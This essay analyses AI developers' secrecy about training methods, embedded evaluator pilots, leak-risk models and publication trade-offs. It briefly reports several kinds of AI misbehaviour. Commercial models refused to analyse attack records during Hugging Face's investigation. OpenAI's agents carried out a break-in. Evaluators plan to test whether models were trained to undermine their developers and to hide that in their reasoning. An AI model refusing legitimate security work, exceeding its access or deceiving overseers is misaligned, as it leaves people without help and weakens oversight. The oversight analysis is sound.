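Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions.

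METR published a large study of Anthropic three weeks later, but had begun the work before the pledge. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees but had no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Faster research also makes each month of secrecy more valuable to the company.

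OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive materials including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), according to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

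Apollo will probably learn the most about training methods. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), or about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will test, among other things, whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers and whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt. The evidence they will see includes relevant code, datasets, and the rewards and reasoning from reinforcement learning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. From this they could work out whether OpenAI had put pressure on the chain of thought. But OpenAI will limit them to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property.

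METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work".

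| Programme | What outsiders see | Does it reveal training methods? | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Unreleased models, sometimes with the raw chain of thought | Rarely | OpenAI approves each publication |
| METR's study of Anthropic, 2026 | Data on training and computing power, test scores, interviews | In part | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
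| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, datasets, rewards and checkpoints for agreed questions | In part | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, internal tests, transcripts from training | Very little | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

None of the OpenAI pilots gives outsiders the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. In the same article, OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that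 assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The pilots are still a large improvement on three weeks with a model, and assessors can now describe the conditions they work under. It is too early to judge the pilots by their findings. When OpenAI made its announcement, Transluce's staff were due to start in early December and Apollo had not given a start date.

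In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" that could be used to compare such arrangements. They run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. OpenAI's pilots probably belong near the bottom, since they are short and the company chooses much of the evidence. The levels would help readers see that two companies that advertise "embedded evaluators" may be offering very different things.

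### Ten thousand researchers

Kokotajlo wants far more people to have access, but only to models. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he proposes that companies let at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model still in internal use, under heavy monitoring. The researchers would look for signs of misalignment and use the models for their own safety work. He expects this and his other transparency measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to these problems. A few executives would still make the decisions, but more people with different views could argue with them.

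When he published the proposal, one reader pointed out that companies don't share versions without safeguards even with academics, and asked whether he simply accepted the risk of misuse. Another replied that companies could filter dangerous requests, and that ten thousand researchers is a far smaller group than the general public. He doubted that misuse on this scale was a serious concern outside biology. Versions without safeguards are harder to monitor, because a researcher testing for dangerous knowledge asks the same questions as someone who wants to use it. The first reader came to think that companies could manage the risk by limiting each person's use and having staff, helped by AI, check about 0.1% of conversations. If ten thousand researchers each had 100 conversations a week, staff would read 1,000 out of a million. A random sample that small would nearly always miss a single bad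 conversation, so the company would still depend on software to pick out suspicious ones.

The other objection was that this openness would help competitors. Test results and access to unreleased models could show them which research to pursue, help them raise money and let them train models on the outputs. The defender answered that companies naturally dislike sharing such information, but that a rule should be judged by its effect on the whole industry. The defender added that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening anyway, while the public has no credible source and can dismiss the rumours as hype. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much faster competitors would progress, though the argument depends heavily on it.

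Limiting how many answers each researcher can collect would make it harder to copy a model. With a limit of 1,000, a competitor would need 800 accounts to match the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. The limits would do less to prevent misuse, because one dangerous answer may be enough for a terrorist.

### How the risk of a leak grows

The number of people matters much more if they are learning a secret method. For illustration, suppose that each person leaks it with probability *p* a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then

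1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, the yearly chance of a leak is about 10% for 100 people, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. To keep it below 10% with 10,000 people, each person would have to leak less than about once in 95,000 years on average. But adding a few people raises the risk only slightly. If 100 employees already know a method, letting in six outsiders raises the yearly chance of a leak from 9.5% to 10.1%.

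Companies can offer wide access to models because they can close the account of anyone who misuses one, but they should show secret methods only to small groups.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Researchers may work on the same computers, so one break-in could expose everything they have seen. They have also passed the same vetting, which may be worse than the company thinks. The table shows how each possibility would change the yearly chance of a leak.

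| Assumption | 6 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent leaks, 0.1% each | 0.6% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| The same, plus a 5% chance of a break-in that exposes the method | 6% | 14% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Vetting equally likely to be good (0.01% each) or bad (0.19% each) | 0.6% | 9% | 47% | 82% |

With six people, nearly all the risk in the second row comes from the shared computers, so the company should spend money on a secure room before it investigates the researchers' friends. Uncertainty about the vetting lowers the chance of a leak from a large group, because everybody in it might be very reliable. But an 82% chance is still far too high for a method the company considers dangerous.

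### When the company chooses its inspectors

A company that controls access may end up with evaluators who are reluctant to criticise it. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

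Employees may be afraid to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make interviews less useful whatever the reason for the dismissals.

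Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying Accenture for its work, and according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to avoid upsetting a business partner.

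Outside researchers who refuse payment from AI companies still depend on them for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts none for its risk assessments or model evaluations. METR lists three model evaluations it did without any company's involvement, all of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

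METR has nonetheless published at least one conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The arrangement therefore allows evaluators to disagree with the company, though one such finding doesn't show that they will always be candid.

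It would help if evaluators were paid from a common fund and had to wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed. OpenAI's protocol already covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Employees need a written promise that they won't be punished for answering an evaluator's questions. Transluce can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than appealing only to managers, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's own organisation.

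Letting someone other than the developer approve the evaluators would be a stronger safeguard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private bodies that the government would authorise and supervise. Developers that chose to join and met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The government could withdraw a body's authorisation, which would give the body a reason to be strict. But Ball wants several bodies to compete, and developers might prefer the most lenient, so his plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A public authority could avoid this problem by assigning an evaluator to each company.

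### Who gets left out

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable but broad enough for a company to reject a persistent critic without admitting why. Export controls could also keep out foreign researchers. The attempt to share the bird flu details selectively in 2012 failed because of similar problems.

Strict publication rules also exclude some researchers. Doctoral students and most academics need to publish, so few would spend a year studying a method they could never write about. That would leave professional evaluators, many of whom know one another and the companies' staff, so they may well share the same blind spots.

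A company could reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria, giving rejected applicants reasons and letting an outsider hear appeals. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Evaluators could also report when a company rejects a proposed team member, without naming the person, and readers would notice if the company kept turning down its critics. Foreign institutes could nominate people for work that doesn't involve controlled methods. Companies could also give many of the people they exclude from the secret material monitored access to models.

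### Results that nobody else can check

METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic freely, but not most of the evidence for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details of what was speeding up the research were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them would risk giving others a "roadmap" to go faster.

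His argument is reasonable if the evidence described new methods, but readers have to take that on trust too. They have good reason to want to see the evidence. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

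Transluce faces a tighter restriction, because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about these models, which outsiders have no other way to test. The board's committee will receive the full findings but can't repeat the experiments.

Replication doesn't always require publication. A company could give a second team the same evidence and have it work separately, then let both publish their conclusions. Under the earlier assumptions, six more people would add little to the risk of a leak. The evaluators could also try their techniques on an open-weight model and publish everything about that part of the work, so that other researchers could at least check whether the techniques worked.

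Evaluators can limit what they disclose by answering narrow questions. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. If a company claimed that it had never penalised a model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, an evaluator could read the training code and report whether that was true. This would give the public important information about the training while giving competitors very little help in copying it.

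A company could also agree to release each redacted passage after a fixed time unless an independent reviewer found it still dangerous. Some confidentiality duties in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts already lapse after two years, but not those for trade secrets, which would include most unpublished training methods.

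## Weighing secrecy one method at a time

A company that applies the same secrecy rule to all its training methods will make the wrong choice for some of them. It may one day publish a technique that mainly helps people make weapons if it publishes everything, but keeping everything secret will also hide ways of making models safer that competitors and outside researchers could use.

Some people favour a single rule. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an arms control deal between the United States and China. Roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and the two countries could agree to ban research that worried them. A ban might stop a dangerous method that needs a large data centre, because inspectors can find data centres, but it would come too late for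 a method that works on a few rented chips, because everyone would already have read it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to each organisation, which should weigh a method's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. That is sensible, but it leaves out how secrecy harms people outside the organisation.

### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research does more to cause misuse or to prevent it. They wrote after the debate over GPT-2, when many AI researchers were using arguments for openness from computer security.

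An attacker gains from a publication only if they can use it and would not have learned the same thing without it. The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to make the discovery themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mostly helps very capable groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

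Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, enough of them work on a solution, and a good solution exists and can spread. It usually helps with software, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. It helps much less with locks: in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publication helps even less in nuclear engineering, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

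Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was harder to defend against than ordinary software flaws because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't simply stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects AI-generated material helps only partly. When the makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

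Hacking is a leading worry in 2026, and it belongs to the field where they thought openness worked best. But their comparison assumes that fixes arrive quickly. Software maintainers have been slow to patch the flaws that Mythos found, so publishing a method that finds flaws faster could help attackers for a long time.

Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, and they note that openness also helps outsiders hold laboratories to account. Someone could accept their conclusion about security and still think a company should publish.

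They also advise researchers to judge a whole line of research, because later work may remove the weakness that makes one paper look harmless. More controversially, they tell researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will publish soon, and to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is more useful to a government or a professional body than to a single company, which can't make its competitors keep quiet. If DeepSeek had said nothing in January 2025, it would have delayed the spread of its method only briefly, whereas an agreement among all the groups with a similar method might have delayed it longer. A company deciding alone should therefore expect secrecy to produce a shorter delay than a government writing a rule for everyone should.

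### Who has to wait

Secrecy may delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to hinder. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this possibility with a mathematical model of a developer deciding whether to release a finished AI model's weights.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal a substitute or build one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders are spread over many organisations, often with little money. The developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders the model before releasing it, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them with minimal restrictions. Commey ranks these policies by their total value to society:

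*W* = ∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) [*B*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

*B* is the benefit from ordinary use at time *t*, and *H* is the expected harm. The integral adds up the effects from the decision onwards, and the discount rate *ρ* makes later ones count for less. *I* is a one-time loss that arises mainly because nobody can recall copied weights. Harm grows with the number of opportunistic attackers and with adversaries' lead over defenders.

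Commey assumes that the developer keeps to the policy it announces, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. Adversaries and defenders each have a constant monthly chance of finding one, which doesn't depend on the other group. In the main example, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43.

After a year of restriction, adversaries have a 61% chance of already having a substitute, and defenders have a 50% chance. Release would therefore make a difference in 39% of cases for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so it would help defenders more if the model were equally useful to both. But opportunistic attackers have hardly any other way to get such a model, and release would help nearly all of them. The case for release is therefore stronger when adversaries find substitutes faster, but it still isn't conclusive.

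Commey also gives a real example of restrictions delaying defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack records, so it used an open-weight model instead.

An early start for selected defenders works only if they use it quickly. The chance that a typical one has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute, and before a public release after *τ* years, is

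*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the defenders' rate of deployment and *λ* the adversaries' rate of finding substitutes, both per year. In the main example *μ* is 2.5 and *λ* is 0.95, so a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

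Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions rather than estimating them from data. With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones, in 32.3%. The answer depends on things nobody has measured, such as how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, so the results can't show which policy is best.

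None of these results applies directly to secret methods, because the model concerns weights and assumes the release of training code stays the same. The comparison of delays still applies, as does the difficulty of undoing a release. But a method is of little direct use to a hospital or a petty criminal. Publishing one mainly affects researchers and other developers at first, and affects everyone else when somebody uses it to build a model they can download. A developer also can't attach safeguards to a method, though it can leave out some of the settings.

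### A rough test

The main considerations fit into a simple test. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company should withhold a method if

*A* × *h* > *R* × *b* + *c*

- *A* is how many months secrecy delays attackers.
- *h* is the harm that each month of that delay averts.
- *R* is how many months secrecy delays researchers and defenders.
- *b* is the protective value of their knowledge per month.
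- *c* is the cost of concentrating capability and power in the company.

Comparing harm, protection and concentration of power requires putting them in the same units, which is difficult. Suppose secrecy delays attackers by 2 months and each month of delay averts 5 units of harm. Researchers and defenders wait 12 months and lose 1.5 units a month, and concentration of power adds 2 units of harm. The benefit of secrecy is 2 × 5 = 10 units and the losses are 12 × 1.5 + 2 = 20, so the company should publish.

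Suppose the company lets vetted outsiders study the method, which cuts the average wait to 3 months. The downside of secrecy falls to 3 × 1.5 + 2 = 6.5, while the benefit stays at 10. Withholding the method from the public but giving vetted outsiders access is now better than publishing it, and much better than withholding it from all outsiders. This assumes that no vetted person leaks the method, which would shorten the delay to attackers.

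*A* is the least certain number. The table shows the benefit of secrecy minus its cost for different values, with everything else unchanged.

| Delay to attackers (*A*) | No outside access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −15 | −1.5 |
| 2 months | −10 | 3.5 |
| 4 months | 0 | 13.5 |
| 12 months | 40 | 53.5 |

An error of a month or two in estimating the delay can reverse the decision, and real delays vary far more than that. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, while differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years. Past delays may also be a poor guide to future ones. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI could find many important pretraining advances as soon as 2027. A company with capable AI might then rediscover a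 rival's secret very quickly.

The example also assumes that attackers get the method ten months before researchers do. That is plausible for a state with good spies, but a criminal gang would probably get it only when somebody published it, as researchers would. Suppose states cause 4 of the 5 units of monthly harm and get the method after 2 months, while gangs cause the other unit and get it after 12. The benefit of secrecy is then 2 × 4 + 12 × 1 = 20, which equals the harm it does without outside access. If gangs cause 2 units and states 3, the benefit is 30, which is more than the harm.

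For the same reason, a company isn't necessarily right to publish now just because another group is likely to publish soon. If another group publishes after two months, researchers also wait only two months, and the harm from secrecy falls to 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5, half the benefit. Secrecy has the worst results when attackers can get a method privately and researchers can't.

The test leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as better medicines or cheaper software. Including them would strengthen the case for publication, especially of general methods.

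### Four kinds of method

For a general reasoning recipe like DeepSeek's, the test favours publication, perhaps after a short delay. Rival teams soon find such methods, researchers learn a good deal from them, and the only company with one gains a large advantage. The main risk is that somebody uses the recipe to make an open-weight model better at hacking. A short delay would reduce this risk if the company gave defenders its finished model in the meantime.

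The case for secrecy is clearest when a technique mainly helps people cause mass harm. One example would be a training method that makes a model much better at designing pathogens but adds little to its other abilities. It would probably stay secret for a long time, because few people would be looking for it. Most defenders would need only a warning, and the company could show the method to the few researchers who needed it. Uncertainty about the delay also matters less here. If each month of delay averted 100 units of harm instead of 5, delaying attackers by only six days would offset 20 units of harm from secrecy. But officials should know that the technique exists, because otherwise nobody outside the company would be checking a dangerous capability.

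Safety training methods should usually be public because they help other developers make safer models and give attackers little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of removing dangerous material from training data, which can keep a model from learning about biological threats. A developer could publish how it does this and how well it works, but keep its list of the most dangerous documents secret. Details of a company's internal monitoring need similar care. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), outside experts can use them to find weaknesses, but publishing them could create security problems.

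Some safety methods also make models more capable, as RLHF did. In the discussion under *On closed-door AI safety research*, one participant suggested that a trusted intermediary could judge which details were safe to share. That would be worth trying, though sometimes the same few lines of code produce both the safety benefit and the gain in capability.

For an efficiency improvement, the public benefits of secrecy and publication are often nearly equal. If a company finds a way to train models 20% more efficiently, publishing the method helps attackers only slightly and safety researchers hardly at all. The company can reasonably treat it as an ordinary trade secret, but shouldn't claim that hiding it protects the public.

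But small improvements compound. Six gains of 20% multiply to a roughly threefold gain (1.2^6 = 2.99), about a year's progress in methods, so Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a whole line of research applies here. A company that keeps all six secret gets a considerable lead, and if it publishes all six, dangerous capabilities become cheaper for everyone. It should at least tell regulators the size of the combined gain, which they need to set compute thresholds.

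### Putting a date on a secret

Secrecy can be temporary. In the first example, attackers get the method after two months, and from then on secrecy delays only researchers and defenders. If the company published then, the total harm would be 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5, less than the 6.5 for a year of secrecy with vetted access. It would probably be lower still, because two months of secrecy gives the company less of a lead than twelve.

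Companies rarely find out when an attacker has obtained a method, so they have to guess when to publish it. Publishing too early gives the method to people who would otherwise have waited much longer for it, while publishing too late delays researchers with no safety benefit. A fixed embargo, like Google DeepMind's six months, has the same problem.

A better arrangement would tie the release date to events. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who withhold material immediately register that they have done so and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or defences exist. Until then, they could show it to vetted people who want to repeat the work. The paper compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The register would have to be vague about methods,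 though, to avoid giving rivals a useful clue.

Commey suggests that a developer should also state in its written decision what would make it reconsider, such as a new foreign model, a large fall in costs or a failure to put promised defences in place. For a secret method, the obvious triggers are another group publishing something similar or open-weight models reaching the same capability. If the developer said it was giving hospitals time to prepare and none has started after three months, it should either get them started or stop using them as a reason for secrecy.

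### Who should decide

The developer knows most about the method but also profits from keeping it secret. Commey points out that a company earns money from controlled access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so it may restrict more than is good for society. If other people suffer most of the harm, it can also release too much, for instance to undercut a competitor's product. Publishing a method is therefore no better evidence than withholding it that a company is acting in the public interest.

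Companies have sometimes disclosed information against their commercial interest. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. However, the measurements show OpenAI's progress without revealing the methods behind it.

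The same companies have been more guarded about what outsiders publish. Dario Amodei had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Another person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial trade secrets. In those cases, a company shouldn't be the only one deciding what stays secret.

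An outside reviewer could handle requests to keep a method secret, preferably a public technical institute that can compare several developers' methods. A company that wanted to withhold a method for safety reasons would send the institute a short description, its estimates for each part of the test, and a proposed release date. The institute could publish its decision without describing the method. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly supported sharing general findings about models of AI risk widely and giving sensitive details to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted companies to have some protection from liability, because companies may otherwise hide information that could be used against them in court.

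Reviewers would probably be too cautious, like the officials who guard nuclear secrets, because people would blame them for an attack but not for research that never happened. Secrecy should therefore end on the agreed date unless the reviewers give a new reason to extend it. Experts will still disagree, as members of the biosecurity board did over one of the bird flu papers.

A reviewer's decision would also have limited force. Companies are allowed to keep trade secrets for purely commercial reasons, and making them publish would take a new law that they would certainly fight. Without such a law, the institute could only refuse to endorse a commercial secret as a safety measure. It could do even less if a developer in another country decided to publish the same method. It would have to allow for that possibility when estimating how long secrecy would delay attackers.
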